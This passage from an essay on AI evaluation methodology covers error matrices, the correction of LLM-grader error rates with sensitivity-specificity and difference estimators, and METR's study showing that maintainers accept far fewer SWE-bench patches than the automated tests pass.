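The first system is the best choice only if r is between about 4.4 and 6. Below 4.4, the second system is better, unless r is so low that the agency should help nobody. Above 6, the agency should help everyone who applies, without judging habitability. Evaluators should include these two simple policies in the comparison, because they are easy to overlook when the only question is which system scores higher.

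The agency has to choose r, because an evaluator has no special knowledge of how bad it is to leave a family in a dangerous house. People will disagree about r, but if the report includes the matrix, a tenants' group that thinks r should be 10 can redo the sum in a minute.

### A matrix for open-ended output

Many AI systems write text instead of choosing from a list of labels, so the evaluator has to invent the rows and columns. Suppose the agency's system also writes a short safety report on each home, and inspectors visit 200 homes chosen by simple random sampling. The evaluator sorts each report by how it deals with the home's worst hazard, and each home by how serious that hazard is.

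| The system's report | Serious hazard | Minor hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Names the right hazard** | 18 | 30 | – | 48 |
| **Names a wrong hazard** | 4 | 6 | 14 | 24 |
| **Mentions no hazard** | 6 | 20 | 78 | 104 |
| **Asks for an inspection** | 12 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 | 200 |

This matrix has no diagonal of correct answers, so the evaluator has to decide before grading which cells count as right. If those cells hold the 48 reports that name the right hazard and the 78 that correctly mention none, the system is right 63% of the time. Asking for an inspection counts as abstaining, and leaving out the 24 abstentions raises the score to 72%. A system can improve this score by abstaining on hard cases, so the report should also give the share of cases in which the system did not abstain, here 88%.

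The column for serious hazards is more useful than either score. The system named the right hazard in 18 of these 40 homes and asked for an inspection in 12. In the other 10 (25%), it named the wrong hazard or none at all. The margin of error on that figure is about 13 points because there are so few such homes. The 12 abstentions are nearly as good as right answers if the agency has plenty of inspectors, but little better than misses if it has none. The agency can account for this by giving abstentions their own penalty.

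An error's severity can also depend on how far the answer is from the correct one. Olofsson and colleagues mention an assessment of a global map that scored disagreements by how closely the two classes were related, so confusing two kinds of forest would count for less than confusing forest with water. If the correct answer is "loose chimney", an AI evaluator could count "cracked chimney" as a smaller error than "no damage". These scoring rules belong in the response design.

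If each report lists several hazards, counting hazards makes more sense than counting reports. User's accuracy is then the share of listed hazards that exist, and producer's accuracy is the share of existing hazards that the system lists. Overall accuracy can't be calculated, because nobody can count the nonexistent hazards that the system correctly left out. F1 can still be calculated, which is one good reason it is popular, but it hides the same things as before. The margins of error also have to allow for clustering among hazards from the same report.

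### When readers want one number

An official who must choose quickly between five systems will not study five matrices. Foody argues that no single measure suits every purpose, but a report written for one decision can lead with the figure that matters most to it. The agency's report could open with the fact that the system would refuse aid to 80 of the 200 households that need it. It could rank several systems by total cost at the agency's own value of r. Overall accuracy also ranks systems by cost, but with r fixed at 1, a value hardly anyone at the agency would defend. Using overall accuracy therefore doesn't avoid the objection that r is subjective.

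The figure also has to suit the threshold that the agency set. The decision claim required the right judgment in at least 95% of cases. After a storm that left only 4% of homes uninhabitable, a system that called every home habitable would meet that threshold, because it would be right 96% of the time. Pontius and colleagues call it unscientific for researchers to declare results acceptable. The agency does need a threshold, but it should set the threshold itself and include a limit on how many uninhabitable homes the system can miss.

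The agency may also need a limit on false alarms. Foody gives an example of a demanding target of at least 95% for both overall accuracy and the producer's accuracy of each class. In one matrix that meets it, the map puts 87 of 1,000 cases in the rare class, but only 40 of them belong there. If those cases were homes, the agency would be paying for 47 households that could have stayed where they were.

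## Correct scores for grading errors

For the error matrices in the storm example, we assumed that the right answer was known for every home. But reference labels contain mistakes, and so do a grader's verdicts. An evaluator who knows how often these mistakes happen can use arithmetic to undo some of their effect, although this relies on assumptions that can fail.

### What a small reference error does to the matrix

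The map that finds 90% of a class but appears to find only 76% of it, which Tyukavina and colleagues cite, comes from Foody (2010), in *Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data*. The class covers 20% of the region, the map is 90% accurate and the reference is 95% accurate. Suppose that both are equally accurate inside and outside the class, and that their errors are independent, so the reference is no more likely to be wrong where the map is wrong. For 1,000 pixels, the calculation goes like this:

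| True class and map label | Pixels | Reference puts in class | Reference leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the class, map right | 180 | 171 | 9 |
| In the class, map wrong | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Outside the class, map wrong | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| Outside the class, map right | 720 | 36 | 684 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 230 | 770 |

The assessor sees only the map labels and the reference labels. The map puts 260 pixels in the class (180 + 80), and the reference labels match on 175 of them (171 + 4). User's accuracy therefore appears to be 175/260, or 67.3%, but is really 180/260, or 69.2%. The reference puts 230 pixels in the class, so producer's accuracy appears to be 175/230, or 76.1%, but is really 90%. Most of the gap in producer's accuracy comes from the 36 pixels that the map correctly left out and the reference wrongly included.

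The result is very different if the reference errs only where the map errs, because each of its 50 mistakes then matches a mistake in the map and counts as agreement.

| | Truth | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of region in the class | 20.0% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 90.0% | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| Producer's accuracy | 90.0% | 76.1% | 95.7% |
| User's accuracy | 69.2% | 67.3% | 84.6% |

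The same 95% accurate reference can thus make the map look four points worse or five points better than it is. Foody found the same pattern in simulated maps of land-cover change. With 10% error in the reference, producer's accuracy was 18.5% too low when the errors were independent and 12.3% too high when they were correlated.

Shared errors can even make a classifier that only guesses look accurate. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) tested a classifier no better than a coin toss against a reference that was right 70% of the time and shared its errors. If the classifier is wrong on every case the reference gets wrong, the two agree on 80% of cases.

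Reference errors distort the results for rare classes most. In another of Foody's examples, a class covers 0.5% of a region and the reference is 80% accurate. Of 1,000 pixels, five belong to the class, and the reference labels four of them correctly. It also wrongly assigns a fifth of the other 995 pixels, or 199, to the class. The class therefore appears to cover 20.3% of the region, about 40 times its real extent. Producer's accuracy also becomes meaningless, because nearly all the pixels that the reference assigns to the class don't belong to it. In *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024), Foody shows that the apparent producer's accuracy of an 85% accurate map can fall to about 15% when a class is very rare.

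AI evaluators face the same problem when they look for rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and a grader wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the evaluator will report a harmful-answer rate of about 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate.

### The sensitivity–specificity correction

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of good outputs it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of bad outputs it fails. If θ is the true share of good outputs, the grader will pass a share

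p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the good outputs it rightly passes, and the second is the bad ones it wrongly passes. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It also works for Foody's map, with the reference in place of the grader. The apparent 23.0% becomes (0.23 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.18/0.90, or 20%.

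To correct the map's accuracy, an assessor can apply the formula separately to the pixels that the map puts in the class and those it leaves out. With independent errors, the formula estimates that 180 and 20 pixels, respectively, truly belong to the class, which gives the true producer's accuracy of 90%. With shared errors, it estimates 230 and −30. The total is still 200, so the estimate of the class's area is right, but a negative count is impossible. The correction fails because it uses a single pair of error rates for the reference, and shared errors make those rates differ between the two groups.

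Correcting an AI system's score has three requirements. The evaluator needs good estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which usually come from a *calibration set* of outputs that both the grader and human experts have judged. These rates must also hold for the outputs in the test. Finally, the two rates must add up to more than 1, because at exactly 1 the grader passes good and bad outputs equally often.

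The requirement that the rates carry over is the hardest to meet. A language model may grade more leniently when answers are long, for example, or written in its own style. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) suggests estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting within each group and then combining the results. *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a regression that estimates how a grader's scores depend on an answer's length and on which model wrote it.

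Even when these requirements hold, uncorrected scores mislead. Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. This grader overstates the accuracy of any system that is right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of better ones. It also shrinks the differences between systems by a factor of 0.6 (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), so a real improvement of ten points shows up as six.

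### A grader that passes almost everything

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues at the National University of Singapore measured these rates in *Beyond Consensus* (2025). They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then all 14 judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had checked the feedback from six of the models.

Most of the models passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy did not reveal this because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A grader with rates of 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a grader that passed everything.

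Suppose such a grader passes 80% of a system's answers. The correction gives

(0.80 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.05/0.21,

so only about 24% of the answers are good. This seems absurd until one works out the possible scores. A system that was always wrong would still score 75%, and a perfect one would score 96%, so 80% is close to the bottom of the range.

The 24% estimate also depends heavily on the grader's specificity. If the specificity were 20% instead of 25%, the corrected score would be 0%, and if it were 30%, the corrected score would be 38%. An evaluator using this grader could conclude that the system is probably poor but couldn't tell how poor it is.

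Having many models vote did little to fix the leniency, because the models tended to miss the same mistakes. A majority vote of the 14 models caught only 19% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when any four models objected raised this to 31%. Jain and colleagues got their best results by estimating each grader's error rates from the human-checked feedback and correcting for them. When they calibrated on five models' feedback, their estimates of how much of a model's feedback was valid were off by at most 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 points for the four-objection rule.

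The newest of these graders date from 2025, and all were doing the same difficult task. Newer models may be less lenient. To correct their scores, evaluators need the error rates of their own grader on their own task.

### The uncertainty of a corrected score

Suppose the relief agency now has 10,000 habitability judgments and a language model to grade them. The grader passes 8,000, or 80%. Inspectors then visit a random sample of 400 of the homes and decide whether each of the system's judgments was right.

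| | Inspectors: judgment right | Inspectors: judgment wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes** | 232 | 84 | 316 |
| **Grader fails** | 4 | 80 | 84 |
| **Total** | 236 | 164 | 400 |

The grader's sensitivity is 232/236, or 98.3%, and its specificity is 80/164, or 48.8%. The corrected score is (0.800 + 0.488 − 1) / (0.983 + 0.488 − 1), or 61%.

A margin of error based only on the 10,000 graded judgments would be less than one point, which is far too narrow because the agency has estimated the grader's rates from just 400 homes. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as

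[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / (sens + spec − 1)²,

where n is the number of outputs the grader judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the calibration set. In the example, this gives a standard error of 3.5 points. Their 95% interval, which includes small adjustments for limited samples, runs from 54% to 68%.

More grading by the language model would barely narrow this interval, since n appears only in the first term. Most of the uncertainty arises because the agency estimated specificity from only 164 wrong judgments. If a more accurate system is right 95% of the time, 400 random visits will include only about 20 wrong judgments, and a specificity near 50% will have a margin of error of about 22 points. An evaluator can add wrong judgments from earlier systems to the calibration set, because it doesn't need the same mix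 of good and bad outputs as the test. But the grader must catch the earlier systems' mistakes as reliably as the current system's.

Lee and colleagues checked their intervals on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models answered better. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and a tenth of the human votes for calibration. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time for each of six models, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

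The corrected score can even be less precise than the inspectors' verdicts alone. The inspectors found 236 of 400 judgments right, or 59% with a standard error of 2.5 points. The agency would get a more precise score from these verdicts alone than from the grader with this correction.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does help. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q and the grader judges a very large number of outputs, the correction beats the same number of expert labels used directly when

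θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)².

With a 90% accurate grader, this holds for systems that are right between 17% and 83% of the time. For a system that is right 95% of the time, the grader would have to be about 96% accurate.

### Start from the experts' labels

The inspectors visited a random sample, so the agency can use their visits more efficiently by estimating the error in the grader's pass rate and subtracting it. Among the 400 homes, the grader wrongly passed 84 and wrongly failed 4, so its pass rate was too high by (84 − 4)/400, or 20 points. Subtracting this from 80% gives 60%.

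Survey statisticians call this a *difference estimator*, and machine-learning researchers call it *prediction-powered inference*. It doesn't require the grader's errors to follow any pattern, because the experts' labels measure the average error directly. A better grader improves only the precision of the estimate. Map makers reason similarly when they estimate deforestation from the reference sample and use the map only to narrow the margin of error.

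The standard error is √((a + b − (a − b)²) / m), where a is the share of the sample that the grader wrongly passed, b is the share it wrongly failed and m is the number of cases the experts judged. With a = 0.21, b = 0.01 and m = 400, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points.

A very poor grader can make the difference estimator less precise than the experts' labels alone. A refinement avoids this by giving the grader a weight λ:

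estimate = experts' average + λ × (grader's pass rate on all cases − grader's pass rate in the sample).

With λ = 1, this is the ordinary difference estimator, and λ = 0 leaves the grader out. The best weight here is about 0.69, which gives 59% + 0.69 × (80% − 79%) = 59.7%. Map makers could get the same figure from their usual formula by treating the grader's verdicts as strata. Inspectors found that 73.4% of the judgments the grader passed and 4.8% of those it failed were right, and 0.8 × 73.4% + 0.2 × 4.8% is also 59.7%.

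| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's pass rate, uncorrected | 80% | 0.4 points, but biased |
| Sensitivity–specificity correction | 61% | 3.5 points |
| Inspectors alone | 59% | 2.5 points |
| Difference estimator | 60% | 2.1 points |
| Difference estimator, best weight | 59.7% | 2.0 points |

This advantage extends beyond the example. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that with large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the sensitivity–specificity correction. The proof assumes that the cases experts judge are a random subset of the cases being scored.

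The difference estimator can be badly wrong without that assumption. Suppose the agency installs a new version that judges 90% of homes correctly, and reuses the old 400 inspections. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, it will pass about 94% of the new judgments. Subtracting the old error of 20 points gives 74%, which is 16 points too low, while the sensitivity–specificity correction gives the right answer. The grader's average error has fallen because the new version gives it fewer wrong judgments to pass.

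### How many expert labels a grader can save

With the best weight, the 400 inspections are about as informative as 590 would be without the grader. That gain is useful but far too small for the grader to replace the inspectors.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that such modest savings are to be expected. When graders and experts both give pass-or-fail verdicts, the number of expert labels is effectively multiplied by at most

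1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the grader agrees with the experts no more often than the evaluated system is right (and at least half the time). A grader that is no more accurate than the system can therefore at best halve the number of expert labels needed, even if it grades millions of outputs.

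To see why the limit exists, suppose a system is right 90% of the time and its grader misjudges 10% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the grader will fail 90 of the 100 bad ones and 90 of the 900 good ones. Half of its "fail" verdicts are wrong, so they are a poor guide to which outputs are bad. In this case, using the grader makes each expert label worth about 1.6 labels without it.

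The limit matters most for new models that are better than any available grader. In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Letting the grader give probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts helped somewhat, but the saving stayed below a factor of two when the evaluated model was better than the grader.

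The limit doesn't apply if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If a grader makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum saving rises to a factor of four. The limit doesn't apply to the agency's grader either, since it agrees with the inspectors on 78% of homes and the system is right on only about 60%. But it saves only a third of the visits, so using a grader that is more accurate than the system doesn't guarantee larger savings.

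### Comparing systems

A grader's mistakes don't cancel out when an evaluator compares two systems, because the grader may be more lenient with one of them. A weak grader can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a grader answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and uses its own answers as the key. System A gets those 84 right plus 4 more and shares the grader's other 12 mistakes, so it scores 96. System B gets the 84 right plus 10 more and shares only 6 mistakes, so it scores 90. System B is more accurate but scores lower because it disagrees with the grader only where the grader is wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that the better system loses whenever both systems are right on every yes-or-no question that the grader gets right.

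Reusing one calibration set for both systems can make matters worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the grader, the results for Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
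|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Sensitivity–specificity correction, shared calibration | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Sensitivity–specificity correction, separate calibration | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted difference estimator, separate calibration | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared calibration made a wrong estimate much worse, and its interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. The correction divides by the grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, against 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the rates. The weighted difference estimator gave the correct winner, but its interval excluded the true lead.

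Fiedler recommends calculating this quantity for each model before trusting a comparison. A large difference between the models is a clear warning, but the comparison can still be wrong when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the grader's quality didn't differ significantly between the two models, and their true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. The correction with shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

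### When to correct and when to relabel

If experts can judge a random sample of the system's outputs, the weighted difference estimator is usually the best choice. The evaluator should draw a new sample for each system, large enough to give the precision needed. The agency needs at least 95% of judgments to be right, so an estimate of 60% with a margin of four points is enough to show that the system falls short. If the estimate were 94% with the same margin, the agency would need more inspections to tell whether the system meets the requirement.

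The sensitivity–specificity correction is more useful when new expert labels are unavailable, or when the calibration set has a different mix of good and bad outputs from the new system. But the evaluator needs a reason to believe that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are similar on the new system. Even a few dozen expert checks on that system could reveal a large change, such as a drop from catching half of the mistakes to catching hardly any.

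Map assessors can sometimes correct for errors whose cause they understand well. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a simulated map that was 93% accurate but appeared 7.6% less accurate because the reference locations were uncertain by one pixel. A correction based on how often each class lies next to the others reduced the bias to 0.26%.

When a class is rare, correcting for a poor reference is close to hopeless. In Foody's example of the class that covers 0.5% of a region, the formula recovers the right figure if the assessor knows that the reference's specificity is exactly 80%. An assessor who believes it is 79% gets a corrected area of −1.2%, and one who believes it is 81% gets 2.1%. The only good remedy is better labels, so an AI evaluator looking for rare harmful answers should have experts review every answer the grader flags and a random sample of the rest.

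Relabelling is also the better choice if the experts' labels are doubtful, since both methods treat those labels as the truth. If the experts all make the same mistake, the corrected score will include it. When experts disagree, combining their labels into one can make a grader hard to assess. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups cases by how much the human raters agree, and within each group compares the grader with a person whose ratings were held back.

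Sometimes the evaluator can improve the grader instead. The agency could read the 84 judgments that its grader wrongly passed. If most involve damage that the claim files mention only in passing, clearer instructions might help the grader catch it. The agency would then need inspections of a new random sample to measure the revised grader, because the new instructions would be tuned to mistakes in the old sample.

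## Passing tests and usable code in AI programming

Software tests are among the cheapest ways to grade AI models, and companies long cited scores on SWE-bench Verified to show how well their models program. Some of its tests are faulty, but even a sound test checks only what the code does when it runs. The maintainers who decide which changes go into a project also have to read the code and work with it for years.

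In March 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how far these two standards differ. Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush started from a possible decision claim, that a model scoring 60% on SWE-bench Verified can resolve 60% of the real issues that open-source projects face.

### METR's maintainer study

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects are among the benchmark's 12 and account for 95 of its 500 tasks. Five models from mid-2024 to late 2025 had already attempted the tasks: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of the models' patches, or proposed changes to the code. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written for the same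 tasks, which METR drew at random from those the projects had merged into their code.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR didn't tell them who had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being acceptable. METR asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the models to write any.

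On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.2). But the maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that the human patches score 100%. This reduced the gap to 24.2 points (standard error 2.7).

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. These estimates are shaky because few tasks in the benchmark are very short or very long.

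The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some patches didn't fix the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved on its predecessor's acceptance rate, though many of its failures now involved only code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models. A single acceptance rate hides these differences, which would matter to a team with time to tidy up code.

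### The tests as a map

A map assessor would treat the test results as map labels and the maintainers' judgments as reference labels. The patches then fall into two strata, those that passed the tests and those that failed. The maintainers reviewed all 265 usable patches that passed but only 31 that failed. METR counted the unreviewed failing patches as unacceptable.

METR didn't publish an error matrix, but its figures allow a rough reconstruction. The two average gaps and the 68% baseline imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23% of all attempts. The 31 failing patches covered 27 issues, and METR found one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. If the same share of all failing patches are acceptable, 1,000 attempts would look like this:

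| | Maintainer accepts | Maintainer requests changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests pass** | 230 | 350 | 580 |
| **Tests fail** | 16 | 404 | 420 |
| **Total** | 246 | 754 | 1,000 |

User's accuracy for "pass" is 230/580, or 40%, which is the relevant figure for someone who wants to merge every patch that passes the tests. METR reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches after adjusting for the 68% baseline, which raises the 40% to 58%.

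Producer's accuracy is 230/246, or 93%, so the tests seem to miss few acceptable patches. This estimate depends on a single issue, much as the one for deforestation depended on three pixels. The 27 issues came from a pilot and a later check, not a random sample. Even if METR had drawn them at random, one error in 27 would be compatible with a true error rate as high as 19%, which would lower producer's accuracy to about 74%. Reviewing a random sample of 50 failing patches would have taken about as much work as reviewing the human patches and would have made this estimate much more reliable.

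The main result holds despite this uncertainty. If 19% of the failing patches were acceptable, maintainers would accept about 31% of all attempts, still 27 percentage points below the automated score.

A map assessor would notice two weaknesses in the response design. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks on such old versions of the code, so METR told them the patches had passed tests. They didn't know who had written each patch, but they did know its test result, the equivalent of the map label, which probably made them more inclined to accept it. The true gap may therefore be larger.

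The other weakness is that only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so we can't tell how often two maintainers would disagree about the same patch. METR split scikit-learn's patches between its two maintainers, and the other projects had only one maintainer each. The normalized gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The models may have written worse code for pytest, or pytest's reviewer may have been stricter about AI-written code. A second reviewer for a subsample of patches would have helped separate these explanations.

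### What dividing by 68% assumes

METR's normalization is the sensitivity–specificity correction from the previous section with the maintainers as the grader. If all the human patches are good, the maintainers' sensitivity is 68%. With specificity set to 1, the formula becomes

θ = (p + 1 − 1) / (0.68 + 1 − 1) = p / 0.68,

so if maintainers accept 34% of the patches they review, the corrected share is 50%, as in METR's own example. Setting specificity to 1 means assuming that maintainers never accept a bad patch. METR didn't test other values, but the effect is easy to calculate. If maintainers wrongly accept 10% of bad patches, the corrected share is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or only 41%.

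In METR's data, this applies only to the patches that passed the tests, because METR counted nearly all the others as rejected without a review. With 10% wrong acceptances, about 51% of the patches that passed would be good instead of 58%, and the normalized gap would grow from 24 points to about 28.

Maintainers seem to accept bad patches rarely, since they rejected nearly all of the 31 that failed the tests. But a bad patch that passes the tests probably has subtler faults. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by coding agents that were meant to make software run faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the gain, while 9 brought no significant improvement or made things worse. Speed is hard to judge by reading code, so 10% may be too high for ordinary bug fixes. METR could have estimated how often maintainers accept bad patches by planting known bugs in some of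 the human patches.

The 68% is also uncertain. It comes from only 47 patches, so its margin of error is about 13 points, and METR's error bars leave this uncertainty out. Including it would raise the standard error of the normalized gap from 2.7 to about 4.3 points. The gap would then be somewhere between 16 and 33 points, still far from zero.

METR notes that maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches, since these were already part of their projects. If they would have accepted only 60% of equally good patches they had never seen, the 34% would become 57%, and the normalization would understate the models' performance. Maintainers may also have guessed which patches came from AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they were to accept, without asking for more explanation, changes that had passed automated checks. For refactors, which reorganize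 code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated AI-generated changes lower than human ones and 21 rated them higher. Blinding reduces this bias but can't remove it if AI-written code has a recognizable style.

It's also debatable whether rejecting a human patch was a mistake. The maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so many rejections were probably over details on which reviewers differ. But some of the old patches may fall short of what the projects now expect. A company that wants to know how many AI patches its reviewers will accept as submitted should use the raw rate, about 23% of attempts, but comparing AI patches with human ones requires the normalized rate, about 33%.

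### One attempt and no feedback

The models had one attempt at each task and never saw a reviewer's comments. Human developers usually revise their work after getting comments, and the 47 human patches were the finished versions. METR says that it isn't comparing AI with humans under equal conditions. It also doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems with style and conventions.

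I find this objection strong. If one round of comments fixed half of the rejected patches that had passed the tests, acceptance among passing patches would rise from 40% to 70%, about the same as for the human patches. Nobody measured how many of these patches a round of comments would fix. Each round also takes a maintainer's time, so a fair comparison would count the hours that people and AI agents each need to get a patch merged.

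The software that ran the models matters too. METR took the patches from runs by the research organization Epoch AI, whose scores tended to be lower than those AI companies reported for the same models. Epoch significantly upgraded this software in February 2026, after those runs, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. METR guesses that a weaker set-up lowers the automated score and the maintainers' acceptance about equally, but didn't test this.

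The objection doesn't justify inferring usable code from the benchmark score, because the automated score came from the same single attempts and was still far above the share that maintainers accepted. It does mean that the low acceptance rate is only limited evidence of what the models could do with feedback. A company that plans to let an agent revise its work should test the agent with revisions allowed.

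### Trends and newer models

METR found that the normalized acceptance rate rose more slowly than the automated score, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5), but calls this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when only models that were the best available at release are included, and for scikit-learn the acceptance rate rose faster than the automated score.

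A blog post, Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, went further and concluded that models had not become better programmers for over a year. It predicted each model's acceptance rate from the others' rates, and a flat line had a smaller squared error (0.0100) than METR's rising line (0.0129). But with only five models, each prediction rests on four noisy points, and a flat line can easily have the smaller error even when models are improving. Acceptance rates also miss progress like Claude Opus 4's, where a patch that would once have failed the tests now fails only on style.

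The post noted that nobody had measured acceptance as carefully for later models. That still seems to be true in December 2026. The nearest thing to a repeat is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task writing down what they would require before merging a solution. Software tests check some of these requirements and a language model checks others. A solution that fails any essential requirement, or "blocker", scores zero.

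In one task, the model had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same today, but if someone later changes where the function sends its text, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had made this kind of error a blocker, and a test of the program's output would not have caught it.

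Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) scores Claude Opus 5.5 at 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. These scores are not acceptance rates, because a solution that clears every blocker can still lose marks for lesser faults. The share of solutions that cleared every blocker must therefore be at least as high as the score. The results show that the newest models still often miss requirements that maintainers consider essential. They can't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed, because the tasks are harder than those in METR's study and Cognition reports no human baseline and no tests-only score for the same solutions.

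### After the merge

A maintainer's approval is still only a prediction that the code will be useful. Two studies from 2026 follow AI-assisted work further.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI in June 2025. Merged pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review and accepted, rose from 21.2 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper compares developers before and after they started using AI, and with colleagues in the same months, and attributes an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. Some or all of the rest may also be due to AI, but the data can't show how much.

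The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that the code is as good as before. Developers undo a change when somebody notices serious harm, but rarely because the code is verbose or ignores conventions, so an unchanged share of reversions is compatible with METR's results. Reversions per developer increased by about 1.4 times, but their share stayed low because the number of other pull requests grew faster.

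Meanwhile, the share of the company's pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review took over much of the work. A merged pull request in 2026 had therefore often passed a weaker check than one in 2024, and a count of merges doesn't show this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for the others.

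Whether AI saves developers time is a separate question, and attempts to measure it have run into a sampling problem. METR found in early 2025 that AI slowed experienced open-source developers down. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR says newer models appear to speed them up, but some developers declined to join the follow-up trial or kept some of their work out of it. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than in the raw data, and now considers this trial method unreliable.

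Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Adopting every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software rose by 30%.

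The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents can't release software themselves. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, which is fairer to compare with the 30%. Most of the extra activity still didn't lead to extra releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch.

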